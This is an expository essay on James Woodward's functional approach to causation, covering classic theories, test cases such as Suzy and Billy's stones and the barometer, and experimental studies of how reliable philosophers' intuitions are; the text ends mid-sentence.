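# Woodward's Functional Approach to Causation: What Causal Thinking Is For

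## How philosophers have analysed causation

Philosophers since at least David Hume, in the eighteenth century, have tried to say what relation holds between a cause and its effect, such as a drought and the famine it brings. One long-standing method is to define causation and test the definition against imagined cases. James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, offers an alternative in his functional approach, which he set out at length in *Causation with a Human Face* (2021). It asks which goals causal thinking serves, how well it serves them, and what in the world makes that possible.

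### Kinds of event and particular events

"Drowsy driving causes crashes" and "the drought caused the famine" are both causal claims, but they relate different things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) explains. Philosophers call the first a type-level claim because it concerns drowsy driving in general. The second concerns one drought and one famine, so it is a claim about actual causation, which older writers call "token" or "singular" causation. Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, note that lawyers writing about torts used the term "actual causation" for some time before it became standard in philosophy.

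A type-level truth does not settle what caused what on a given occasion. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet one smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, discusses a harder example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets the forest alight. Most people say the April rain did not cause the June fire, because rain puts fires out. Hall replies that this is a truth about kinds of event. It leaves open whether this particular rain was among the causes of this particular fire, and there is some reason to count it, since the rain is part of the reason the forest was still standing in June.

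Some philosophers hold that type-level causation is a relation in its own right. Others think that type-level claims only generalise over particular cases. Hall takes the second view in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation* (2013), written with L. A. Paul. He compares such claims with "hens lay eggs", a loose generalisation about individual hens that nobody would take to report a special relation between a type of animal and a type of product. The theories below are mostly theories of actual causation.

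### Proposing a definition and refuting it

The traditional method is conceptual analysis, in which a philosopher proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for one event to cause another. Critics then look for a counterexample, which is a described case where the conditions hold but people judge that there is no causation, or where the conditions fail but people judge that there is. If critics find one, the proposer revises or abandons the conditions. The evidence consists of people's judgments about cases, which philosophers often call intuitions, and there is disagreement about how strong this evidence is.

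According to Hume's regularity theory, a cause comes before its effect, adjoins it in space and time, and belongs to a kind of event that is always followed by events of the effect's kind. That last condition is too strict for ordinary causes, since many short circuits start no fire. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie dealt with this by treating a cause as one part of a larger set of conditions. In his example, a short circuit causes a house to burn down. The short circuit was not enough by itself, but it was enough together with other conditions, such as the oxygen in the room and the absence of a sprinkler, and those conditions would not have been enough without it. A different set of conditions, including an arsonist and petrol, would also have been enough to burn the house down.

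Hall (2024), in *Causation with a Human Face*, a review of Woodward's book of that name, states a simple analysis in Mackie's style. An event C causes an event E if and only if:

1. C and E both occur;
2. C occurs before E;
3. there is some true statement P about the circumstances such that P, the laws of nature and the occurrence of C together entail that E occurs, while P and the laws alone do not.

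The short circuit meets all three conditions, but so does the drop of a barometer's needle an hour before a storm. Both events occur, and the needle drops first. P can consist of two facts about that afternoon: the needle would not drop unless the air pressure had fallen, and the air was so warm and moist that a fall in pressure would bring a storm. Given P and the laws, the needle's drop entails that the pressure had fallen, and so that the storm came. Without the needle's drop, P and the laws leave open whether the pressure fell, so they do not entail the storm. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that the needle's drop caused the storm.

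This went wrong because the falling pressure caused both the needle's drop and the storm. This common cause makes them correlate, meaning that they tend to occur together, though neither causes the other. Similarly, smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers and lung cancer are correlated, but scrubbing the fingers doesn't protect against cancer. Statisticians call this confounding. The common cause makes the relation between its two effects look causal to anyone who has data only on those effects. Such a correlation may still be an excellent guide to what will happen next, which is why barometers are useful for forecasting storms.

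Mackie knew about the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) reports his own version, in which factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London go home a moment later. His theory implied that the Manchester hooters were a cause of the London workers' leaving. He concluded that the theory was at best incomplete, because it lacked an account of what he called causal priority. As a first approximation, he suggested that an agent could in principle have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not stop the London workers from going home, so the hooters fail this test. Mackie's final account of priority did not refer to an agent, and he did not think it succeeded.

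Later repairs by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May, and then by Michael Baumgartner, are more ingenious. They list every combination of conditions that suffices for an effect, then remove any combination not needed to cover every case of the effect. For storms, the list includes a fall in pressure, other triggers, and "the needle drops and nobody has knocked the barometer". The needle entry can go because the fall in pressure and the other triggers already cover every storm. The fall in pressure has to stay because a storm also comes when the pressure falls and somebody knocks the barometer, and the needle entry does not cover that case. The repair works only for effects with at least two alternative causes. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther also argued in 2024 that Baumgartner's theory can either define causation in wholly non-causal terms or apply to the standard test cases, but not both. They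 concede that their own regularity theory has the same problem.

### Counterfactual theories and process theories

The American philosopher David Lewis had given up on such repairs decades earlier. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) proposed to build instead on Hume's passing remark that without the cause the effect would not have existed. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Lewis judged whether counterfactuals are true by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true, roughly, when the worlds without c that differ least from the actual world are also worlds without e. In that case e causally depends on c, and c causes e whenever a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. In the barometer example, the storm and the needle's drop both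 depend on the pressure, but the storm does not depend on the needle. A world in which one delicate instrument sticks is closer to the actual world than a world with different weather, and in that closer world the storm still comes. Lewis therefore rejects the argument that if the needle had not dropped, the pressure would not have fallen and there would have been no storm. Philosophers now call such reasoning from an effect back to its cause backtracking.

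Process theories define causation in terms of physical processes. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, began from the difference between a moving car and its shadow. A scratch on the car stays with it, but a distortion in the shadow disappears once the shadow has passed the bump. In his later work, and in that of the philosopher Phil Dowe, a causal process carries a quantity that the laws of physics conserve, such as energy or momentum, and causes act on other things by exchanging such quantities. A cue ball passes momentum to the ball it strikes, but a barometer's needle passes no such quantity to a storm. The theory has difficulty with causes that work by prevention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Bond shoots down a missile over the Atlantic that was heading for the villain Blofeld's compound, so Blofeld survives. No energy passes from Bond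 to Blofeld, who is thousands of miles away. Dowe accepts that Bond's act does not, strictly, cause Blofeld's survival, and says that prevention is a cause-like relation distinct from causation proper. Hall and Paul doubt that any pure version of the theory can work, though they allow that transfers of energy or momentum may have a place in a mixed one.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Another of Hall's stories illustrates the kind of case that has been hardest for counterfactual theories. Suzy and Billy each throw a well-aimed stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters the bottle. A moment later, Billy's stone flies through the place where the bottle had stood. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. We cannot tell the throws apart by type-level knowledge, because both are of a kind that breaks bottles.

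The bottle's shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, since without it Billy's stone would have broken the bottle. Lewis introduced chains of dependence to handle similar cases. Suppose that two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first one fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim. But it does depend on her bullet's being in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet's being in mid-air depends on her having taken aim. A chain of dependence therefore connects her to the death, and none connects him to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows that this solution fails for Suzy. If her stone were removed from the air at any moment in its flight, the bottle would still break, because Billy's stone is on its way and nothing has stopped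 it, so no chain of dependence connects her throw to the shattering.

The repairs to Lewis's theory closely follow the pattern of propose and refute. One proposal was that a shattering a moment later would have been a different shattering, so the actual one did depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis rejected this because it would also make a man's dinner a cause of his death if he then drank poison and the dinner slowed its effect. In 1986 he suggested that Suzy's throw is a cause because, in a world without Billy, the shattering would have depended on a process exactly like it. A counterexample is a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same instant to soldiers who obey the higher rank. The sergeant's shout runs its course just as it would have without the major, so Lewis's suggestion counts it as a cause, but the soldiers advance because of the major's order.

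By 2000 Lewis had a new theory, on which an event is a cause if altering it slightly would alter the effect. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner or used a lighter stone, the bottle would have broken differently, while small changes to Billy's throw make no difference. But larger changes to his throw do, since his stone would have arrived first if he had thrown early enough. So the theory needs a limit on how large an alteration may be, and it is not obvious how to set that limit in a principled way.

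Christopher Hitchcock, Woodward and others instead represent the situation with variables and equations, and ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown while certain other facts stayed the same. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never touched the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, which is the right answer. Hall and Paul object that philosophers have said too little about how to choose the variables, and they suspect that one has to know what caused what before one can choose well. Process theories handle the case easily, because one can trace Suzy's stone to the bottle and Billy's past it. No theory has yet handled the bottle, missile and barometer cases to general satisfaction.

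### Three questions

A formula of the form "C causes E if and only if..." can state what the word "cause" means or what causation is, and its wording does not show which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers often pursue these two projects together and that the two cannot always be kept apart. They are still different projects, and the functional approach adds a third, which is to explain what causal thinking is for.

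Judgments about Suzy and Billy bear directly on what our concept of cause contains, since they show how people apply it. Hall and Paul think that what the concept contains is ultimately a question for psychology, though armchair philosophers can contribute hypotheses worth testing.

Hall and Paul compare the question of what causation is in the world to the question of what makes one moment later than another. Some philosophers hold that a later moment is simply one that lies in the direction in which entropy, roughly the disorder of the universe, increases. That could be true even though hardly anyone has entropy in mind when saying "later". Causation might likewise turn out to be a physical relation that is no part of the ordinary concept. Lewis (2004), in *Causation As Influence*, says that identifying causation with such a relation would be "a physical or metaphysical hypothesis", which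 conceptual analysis could not establish. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, continues work on this question by asking what in the nature of causation makes it possible to infer causes from data.

If someone sees no difference between how air pressure bears on a storm and how a barometer needle does, a conceptual analyst can report that this person's concept of causation is not the usual one. That leaves open what the usual concept does for the people who have it, and whether another concept would do it better. In The Brains Blog's *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, Woodward describes his subject as the role of causal reasoning in human life and the purposes it serves, which he contrasts with inquiries into what causation "is". He chiefly has in mind prediction, manipulation and control.

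## What it means to ask for the function of causal thinking

Philosophers reject the Mackie-style analysis because it counts the drop of a barometer's needle as a cause of the storm. Hall imagines a community whose concept of causation is exactly the one the analysis states, so its members see no difference between causation and a correlation due to a common cause. He asks what, if anything, would be wrong with these people, and why we should not think as they do.

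They would forecast the weather as well as we do, since a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm whether or not one calls it a cause. They would also be right about many causes. A short circuit meets their conditions for a cause, and a householder who repaired the wiring would have fewer fires. But they would be bad at choosing what to change. Their causes of lung cancer would include both smoking and stained fingers, so a doctor using this list would have as much reason to tell patients to wash their fingers as to discourage smoking. Hall thinks we can see "dimly but well enough" that these people would be bad at using what they call causal information to control their world.

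They need not believe anything false. Suppose a fisherman wedges his barometer needle in place to prevent a storm, and the storm comes anyway. His neighbours have nothing to retract, because they had claimed only that particular drops of the needle caused particular storms. Those claims were true by their definition, and they made no claim about this storm, since the needle did not drop. But they had no concept that would have let them foresee that the wedge was useless.

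Woodward (2020), in *Teoría normativa y Psicología descriptiva en la comprensión del razonamiento causal*, makes the general point that there are many correct ways to describe the world, and that someone who reports only correlations makes no mistake. The truth of a description therefore does not explain why we should think in causal terms, or in one causal way rather than another. Woodward holds that any answer has to refer to our goals. Hall's verdict on the community likewise assumes that control is one of its goals. If its members wanted only to forecast, it would be hard to fault them.

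Even if these people would not really be thinking about causation, we would still have to explain what they lose by thinking as they do. Denying that they think about causation settles only which word we should use for what they do, and they could complain just as fairly that we do not think about causation in their sense. Woodward makes the same objection to anyone who defends Lewis's way of comparing possible worlds on the ground that it captures "our" concept. This does not explain why we should use our concept instead of another, and Woodward accepts only an answer that shows how ours serves our goals.

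The reply makes one useful point, that anyone who studies what causal thinking is for must know which thinking is causal. Andersen (2022), in *Review of James Woodward’s Causation with a Human Face*, reports Woodward's view that statistics and machine learning need a connection to human causal judgments for this reason. Without that connection, we would have no grounds for calling a pattern that a program detects causal. Our present concept of causation can identify the subject in this way even if a better concept is possible.

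Hall stipulates that the community does not distinguish causes from mere correlates. Suppose instead that its members have another word, "lever", for anything that would change the outcome if someone deliberately changed it. Smoking is a lever for lung cancer and stained fingers are not, so the doctor would discourage smoking, and the community would manage as well as we do. The thought experiment therefore shows that people who want control have to mark the difference between causes and mere correlates somewhere in their thinking, but not that they have to mark it with the word "cause". They might do so without any word, if they learned by trial and error which things are worth changing.

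This is a reason to study causal cognition as a whole, including the parts people never put into words, instead of the meaning of one term. Woodward's further reason, which Hall finds persuasive, is that some features that matter a great deal to causal thinking play no part in the concept. His main example is invariance, the degree to which a relationship keeps holding when other things change. C can plainly cause E even when the slightest change in the surroundings would have broken the connection, so invariance is not a condition for applying the word "cause". But people who want to use a causal relationship still have good reason to care how invariant it is.

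### The definition and its history

Woodward uses "function" to mean the capacity to serve a goal. Fischer (2023), in *James Woodward*, quotes the central claim of *Causation with a Human Face*, that causal thinking is "at least sometimes useful or functional" because it successfully serves goals that human beings have. Woodward adds that other creatures may have such goals too. The claim is limited to "at least sometimes", so some causal thinking may be useless or harmful. The function belongs to causal thinking rather than to causal relations themselves, since a fall in pressure brings on a storm whether or not anyone finds this useful.

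Much of this was already in Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). There he defended interventionism, the view that X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y, and argued that the ideas of manipulation and control are the key to understanding causation. Hall's only complaint in *Review of Woodward, Making Things Happen* was that the book's subtitle, "A Theory of Causal Explanation", names just one part of its contents. He listed the nature of good philosophical method among the other main topics. Woodward refers readers back to the book when he rejects appeals to "our" concept in his 2020 paper.

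Woodward made the method his main subject in 2012, in his presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association. In the published version, *A Functional Account of Causation* (2014), he advocated understanding causal reasoning through its goals and purposes, and contrasted this with accounts that start from metaphysics or try to reconstruct people's intuitions. The full title of the address calls usefulness "the Only Standard That Matters". He was more conciliatory in *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (2014), a paper from the same summer, where he suggested that philosophers can often recast disputes about what causation consists in as proposals about method.

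Dowe's theory illustrates this recasting. Metaphysicians ask whether Dowe is right to deny that Bond, strictly speaking, causes Blofeld's survival. In his 2020 paper, Woodward asks of such theories whether, given our goals, we should treat these relations as causal, and what purpose it would serve to distinguish dependence that runs through a connecting process from dependence that does not. Anyone who had wanted the missile to kill Blofeld would have needed to stop Bond, whether or not a process connected Bond to Blofeld's survival. The distinction therefore seems useless for control in this case, and someone who wants to keep it has to name another purpose it serves.

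*Causation with a Human Face* (2021) drew extensively on the psychology of causal thinking. Andersen calls this a perhaps surprising direction, because other work on causation was moving towards formal methods and automated discovery. In Brain Inspired's *BI 145 James Woodward*, a podcast interview about the book, Woodward said that he is interested in both how we should reason about causes and how we in fact do. He also said that if we care about causal relations because information about them is useful, an adequate theory has to connect causation with the procedures people have for finding out about it. A relation that nobody could ever detect would not help anyone control anything.

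### Five tasks

Hall, adapting a passage of the 2021 book, divides the programme into five tasks:

1. Describe the structure of human causal cognition, pick out its most important features, and explain how they help people to learn and to make decisions.
2. State the goals that this kind of cognition plausibly helps people to reach, such as prediction, manipulation and control.
3. Explain how and why the different features contribute to those goals.
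4. Describe the structures in the world to which causal cognition responds, such as the way one thing would change under interventions on another.
5. Explain why, and to what extent, reaching the goals is worthwhile, so that it counts as success.

For the barometer, a researcher might begin by establishing that people who see the needle drop expect a storm but do not expect to prevent it by holding the needle. One goal served by this distinction between predicting and preventing a storm is avoiding storm damage, because people can bring in the boats instead of wasting effort on the needle. The relevant facts about the world are that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and that one can move the needle without changing the weather. The remaining question is why the goal is worth pursuing, which is obvious for avoiding storm damage but less obvious for a goal such as assigning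 blame.

Hall argues that describing causal cognition takes philosophers as well as psychologists, because philosophers have supplied many of the hypotheses that psychologists test and the concepts used to state them, and because no experiment can quite settle which features count as important. The last task likewise needs psychology as well as philosophy, since a philosopher who knew nothing of the limits of human thinking might recommend goals that "only angelic causal cognition could achieve". According to Andersen, Woodward wants empirical researchers not only to record people's judgments but also to find out which factors influence those judgments and how the same factors contribute to success or failure.

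Hall says that one has to work at the right level of abstraction and generality, both for the goals and for the structures in the world, but he gives no rule for finding that level. If the goal is as specific as saving one boat from one storm, an explanation of how a feature of human thinking serves it does not extend to other cases. If the goal is as general as getting by in life, almost any feature contributes to it somehow, so the explanation is uninformative.

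### The argument from a feature to a success

Fischer reconstructs the form of argument that Woodward uses. With the distinction between causes and mere correlates as the feature, it runs:

1. People's causal thinking regularly has a certain feature: they distinguish causes from correlates.
2. This feature at least sometimes helps them to reach a certain goal, such as control.
3. Reaching that goal counts as success.
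4. Therefore causal thinking is successful because it has this feature.

The first premise is an empirical claim about how people think. Fischer classes the other two as normative, meaning that they concern what is good or correct. The second seems to be normative only in a thin sense, because once the goal is fixed, whether the feature helps is a matter of fact that can be checked in ordinary ways. In the interview Woodward mentions mathematical proofs that, if certain assumptions hold, a researcher can use non-experimental data to work out what an experiment would have shown. The value judgment is in the third premise, that reaching the goal is success. The argument does not imply that people ought to reason in a certain way simply because they do.

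The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a feature can help sometimes and do harm on balance. People tend to blame a misfortune on whatever came just before it. A diner who falls ill and blames the oysters may be right, but Andersen mentions this tendency, known as *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, as a mistake that people make consistently and that others can reliably induce. Woodward studies what makes causal thinking succeed, and she thinks his project would benefit from a study of what misleads it too.

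Showing that a feature is responsible for success requires comparing people who have it with people who lack it, across the situations they actually meet. Hall makes this comparison by imagining a community just like ours except that its members do not distinguish causes from correlates, and the doctor's soap is the result. Experiments can compare real subjects, but they cannot remove the distinction from an adult's mind.

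### Causal concepts as tools

Woodward describes causal thinking as a tool or technology. Fischer explains the comparison using the example of the word "screwdriver", which classifies objects by what they do. Screwdrivers may differ in length and material, but they all turn screws with slotted heads. Instances of causal reasoning also differ widely, but they all identify relationships people can exploit for manipulation and control.

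Comparing concepts of cause to tools helps explain why none of them is the correct one. There is no true screwdriver, and the best one depends on the screws. The comparison also shows why the functional approach does not make causation a matter of what people find convenient. Causal thinking works only where the world contains relationships that people can exploit, just as a screwdriver works only on screws that fit it. People can also test and improve tools, and Woodward sees the methods of causal inference in statistics the same way.

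Unlike a screwdriver, ordinary causal thinking was not designed for a purpose, and it does not obviously have a single main one. Fischer prefers to compare it to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none perfectly.

### Serving a goal and existing because of it

In the interview Woodward summed up the functional approach as the idea that "we engage in causal reasoning because it's useful for us". This combines the claim that causal reasoning is useful to us now with the claim that its usefulness explains why we have it. Philosophers of biology have long distinguished such claims. For example, heart sounds are useful because they help doctors diagnose disease, but that is not why hearts make them. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Two years later, Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to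 the abilities of the larger system.

Woodward's argument about features and success requires only that the features be useful, but he also suggests an explanation of their origin. In the 2021 book he supposes that some process, perhaps natural selection or learning with feedback, selected the ways of reasoning that contribute best to our goals from among those people might have used. In *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, a comment on the book, the psychologist Patricia Cheng takes up the evolutionary possibility. She notes that insight about rationality has usually flowed from formal analysis to everyday thinking. She guesses that it can flow the other way when rationality in some kind of thinking was crucial to the survival of the species, and she believes that the human assumption of invariance is such a case.

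The three possible origins call for different evidence. Deliberate invention leaves records. In the 1920s the statistician R. A. Fisher gave his reasons for assigning treatments to plots of land at random, so we know that randomised experiments exist because of what they do. Learning is harder to establish, but an experimenter can give feedback to some subjects and not others, and see whose reasoning improves. Claims about natural selection concern ancestors whom nobody can test. In the 2020 paper, Woodward points out that humans are much better than other primates at learning about causes, that even very young children do better than other primates on a number of causal tasks, and that people's abilities improve over time. These facts fit natural selection and learning about equally well.

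They also leave a gap like the one in the barometer case. Humans differ from other primates in language, memory and schooling as well as in how they represent causes. One of these differences might produce both the feature and the success, which would then be correlated although neither caused the other. The claim that causal thinking succeeds because it has a certain feature is itself causal, so it needs the same protection against confounding as any other causal claim.

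A feature may also be a by-product that exists only because something else does. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point against evolutionary biologists in 1979, using the example of spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on arches. Artists have decorated spandrels, but no architect built a dome in order to have them. Causal thinking probably has by-products too. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed viewers two coloured shapes. The first moved up to the second and stopped, and the second then moved off. Viewers had a vivid impression that the first shape had launched the second, though they knew they were looking at moving patches. A quick sense for collisions is plausibly useful, but the impression that coloured patches collide has no evident use and is most likely a side effect of that sense.

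By-products count heavily against the explanation by origin, because a feature that arose as a side effect does not exist for the sake of its own benefits. They count less against the claim that a feature is useful now, since a side effect may turn out to be helpful, as the sound of the heart did. But somebody who expects every feature to have a purpose will nearly always be able to think of one. To guard against this, a researcher can state the goal before looking at the feature, and can check whether people who lack the feature, or have it to a lesser degree, do worse at reaching that goal. Woodward's "at least sometimes" lets him concede that some features of causal thinking serve no purpose. He then has to defend each proposed function separately, because the general success of causal thinking is not enough to support it.

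### Neighbouring methods

Woodward asks what people gain by thinking causally. His functional approach differs from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which has a similar name but is a theory of what mental states are. Functionalists hold that pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, for example that injury typically produces it and it typically leads to wincing. In 1996, Peter Menzies applied the same method to causation, defining it as whatever relation plays the role that our everyday beliefs assign to causes. Menzies was still explaining what causation is, while Woodward does not define causation, or anything else, by its role.

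Woodward is closer to Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 described what he called explication, in which a scientist or philosopher replaces an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should resemble the old one but need not match it in every case. Zoologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap judged the replacement mainly by its exactness and its fruitfulness, meaning its usefulness for stating general laws. Woodward is also willing to depart from ordinary usage, and he too appeals to usefulness. But the goals he considers include those of a farmer or a child with a toy, who state no laws. He also wants to explain why the thinking people already do works as well as it does.

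Conceptual engineering is a more recent name for deliberately assessing and improving concepts, and Woodward uses the phrase "epistemic or conceptual engineer" in the 2021 book. His functional approach overlaps with it considerably, since showing that a concept serves its purpose badly gives a reason to change it. In a well-known example of conceptual engineering, Sally Haslanger asked in 2000 which concepts of gender and race would best serve the fight against injustice, and proposed definitions that she knew conflicted with ordinary usage. Woodward, by contrast, mostly tries to understand a practice that he thinks people are already fairly good at, and he relies on experiments to find out what that practice is.

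The nearest precedent is Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). Craig started from a guess about what the concept of knowledge does for us, whereas philosophers had spent decades on definitions and counterexamples. People need true beliefs and get many of them from others, so they need to pick out good informants. He worked out what a concept with that job would be like and found that it would resemble our concept of knowledge. He began with a simplified imaginary society with a few basic needs, and checked his result largely against ordinary usage. For Woodward, a match with ordinary usage would not by itself show that a concept is a good one to have, and he looks to psychologists for evidence about what people actually do. The two concepts also serve different goals. People need to pick out informants only when there are others around, but someone living alone would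 still need causal knowledge, such as which berries make people ill.

### Knowledge, free choice and responsibility

Woodward describes his study of causation as "a sort of testing ground" for the functional approach. He mentions knowledge, free choice and moral responsibility as other concepts philosophers might apply it to. Hall thinks the list could be much longer, which is partly why he advises philosophers of causation to stop working the way Lewis did and take up Woodward's programme.

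Hall proposes a parallel to his first thought experiment, this time about knowledge, in which a community's only concept of this kind is justified true belief. Philosophers gave up that definition because of cases like the following. A woman reads the time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that she knows the time. Members of the community would say that she knows it.

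Hall leaves it to others to work out what they would lose. If Craig is right about informants, a passer-by who asks the woman for the time gets the right answer today, but risks a wrong one if he goes back to her tomorrow because she knew it last time. This loss seems smaller than the one in the barometer case. It becomes smaller still if the community has a separate notion of a reliable source, just as having the word "lever" would solve the problem for people who confuse causes with correlates.

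Judgments of responsibility are harder to evaluate by their function, because people disagree about the goal. A community might blame a bank clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint as much as one who opened it for a share of the money. If the purpose of blame is to change how people behave, blaming the first clerk is wasted effort, since almost anyone, including that clerk, would do the same again. If the purpose is to give victims their due, we would have to assess the practice differently. Independently of Woodward, Manuel Vargas defended our practices of blame by their effects in *Building Better Beings* (2013), arguing that they help people become better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them.

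As of 2026, nobody seems to have carried out all five of Hall's tasks for any of the three concepts. Woodward has generalised in another direction. *Sketch of some themes for a pragmatist philosophy of science* (Woodward 2020) defends the study of scientific method as a proper concern for philosophers of science, and connects it with the classical American pragmatists' rejection of the idea that a knower is a mere spectator of the world.

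## What intuitions about cases can show

Philosophers who test theories of causation against the story of Suzy and Billy usually take it as settled that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. Woodward also uses such verdicts, but he thinks philosophers are mistaken about what they can learn from them.

### Three readings of a verdict

Some philosophers read the verdict as insight into the nature of causation. On this view, anyone who thinks carefully about the story can see that a certain relation connects the shattering to Suzy's throw and not to Billy's, much as anyone who thinks carefully about whole numbers can see that there is no largest one. Others read it as information about a shared concept. A competent speaker knows how to use the word "cause" even if she cannot define it, so her verdicts show what the word covers.

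On The Brains Blog, Woodward rejects both readings, and he thinks his rejection of the one about a shared concept is the more controversial. In his view, someone who gives a verdict on a case reports how she herself judges it and predicts that other people will judge it the same way. The report is almost trivial, since people are rarely wrong about what they themselves judge. The prediction is an empirical claim that may be false and that experiments can check.

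People can check the insight that there is no largest whole number, because adding one to any candidate produces a larger number. It is hard to see how anyone could check an insight about whether Billy's throw was a cause. The story already contains the relevant physical facts, so a film of the throws would not help two philosophers who disagreed. They could only compare their verdicts on more stories. Kutach, in *Empirical Analyses of Causation*, imagines a psychologist who has an excellent theory of how ordinary people think about energy, including their belief that exercise gives them more of it, and who asks physicists to make their theories agree with it. The physicists would refuse. Kutach thinks that philosophers make the psychologist's mistake when they expect a theory of how the world works to agree with common sense about causes. A defender of insight could reply that physicists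 can measure energy with instruments, whereas we have nothing better than judgment for causation. That would explain why philosophers rely on verdicts about cases without showing that those verdicts are reliable.

A philosopher's own verdict on a case is evidence about only one person, which makes it weak support for the claim that people share a concept of causation. Bernstein's *Intuitions and The Metaphysics of Causation* mentions psychological studies which suggest that culture affects how people attribute causes, for example how far they trace an action to the agent's personality. If verdicts on a case differ between cultures, a survey in one culture reveals only that culture's concept. Even universal agreement might come from a common bias or a common interest in assigning blame. A shared concept may well be the best explanation of such agreement, but that is a psychological hypothesis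 with rivals, and nobody can test it against them by consulting more of their own verdicts.

It follows that a philosopher's intuition, like a survey result, is evidence about patterns in people's judgments. If a philosopher writes that Billy's throw was intuitively not a cause, and most of 500 subjects say that it was, her prediction about people's judgments has failed. But neither her intuition nor the survey shows whether the throw really was a cause.

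### How well philosophers predict other people's verdicts

Woodward thinks philosophers are usually, though not always, right about how others will judge. Counterfactual theories of causation are one example of their success. In The Brains Blog's *Empirical Results concerning Causal Reasoning and Their Philosophical Significance*, Woodward cites experiments in which ordinary subjects readily connect causal claims with counterfactuals. The subjects also distinguish counterfactuals about interventions from backtracking ones, which Lewis had excluded decades earlier without running any experiments.

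Intuitions about absences are more mixed. If the rope that Susan is climbing had broken, she would not have reached the top, so on a simple counterfactual theory the rope's not breaking is a cause of her success. Machery and Livengood (2007), in *The Folk Probably Don't Think What You Think They Think*, tested whether people agree. According to Henne (2013), in *Cause by Omission and Norms*, 95 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh read that Susan, a very good climber, had to climb a rope in gym class and climbed all the way to the rafters. They then rated a claim from 1 (total disagreement) to 7 (total agreement). For 49 of them, the claim was that the rope's not breaking caused Susan to reach the rafters, and the mean rating was 2.73, well below the neutral 4. For the other 46, the claim was that she reached the rafters because the rope did not break, and the mean rating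 was 3.50.

Nobody normally mentions that a sound rope held, so the subjects may have found the sentence odd without thinking it false. In a second experiment the rope was frail and dangerous, so it was worth mentioning that it held. The mean for "caused" was still only 3.06, compared with 4.00 for "because". People do not seem to count an absence as a cause merely because the effect depended on it. They do count some absences, though. Henne notes that people commonly say that someone's not watering the plants caused them to die.

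The rope results count against a simple counterfactual theory of what people mean by "cause", but it is less clear that they show philosophers to be poor predictors of people's judgments. Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley (2013), in *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think*, asked philosophers to predict the results of four studies with allegedly surprising findings, including the rope study. According to Liao, in *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?*, the 331 respondents were all academic staff or graduate students at leading philosophy departments, and were told not to predict any result they had already heard about. For the frail rope, 84.1 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with 93.4, 79.1 and 85.5 per cent for the other three studies. Most respondents therefore predicted a result that the title of Machery and Livengood's paper had suggested philosophers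 would not expect. Machery and Livengood themselves wrongly predicted that the ratings for "caused" and "because" would not differ.

Liao draws a less flattering conclusion from the same data, because a majority can be right even when many of its members make mistakes. Of the 237 philosophers who made at least three predictions, 48.1 per cent got all of them right, and the median philosopher got roughly one in five wrong. Errors tend to cancel out in a large group if people judge independently. But an intuition in a philosophy article usually comes from one author, who cannot tell which of her predictions are wrong. Referees may not correct her, since graduate training teaches each generation the same verdicts. Liao adds that beating chance is not a sign of special expertise, because untrained people also beat chance when they guess the results of psychological studies.

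An error rate of one in five would matter a great deal for a theory that rests on many verdicts. If errors were independent, ten verdicts would all be correct only about one time in ten. The rate for ordinary cases is probably lower, since Dunaway and colleagues chose studies with a reputation for surprising results, and few people would doubt the usual verdict on Suzy. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, a leading defender of conceptual analysis, wrote that he favours opinion polls about cases "when it is necessary". Liao's figures suggest that a philosopher working alone often can't tell when a poll is necessary.

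Theorists who try to match ordinary verdicts do not always succeed. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested three theories of actual causation that use variables and equations, two of which also take account of what is normal or typical. All three conflicted with untrained people's verdicts on several variants of one simple story.

### What a verdict leaves out

Even an accurate prediction does not settle why people judge as they do. Henne describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both regularly take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Subjects agreed that Professor Smith caused the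 problem but did not agree that the assistant did.

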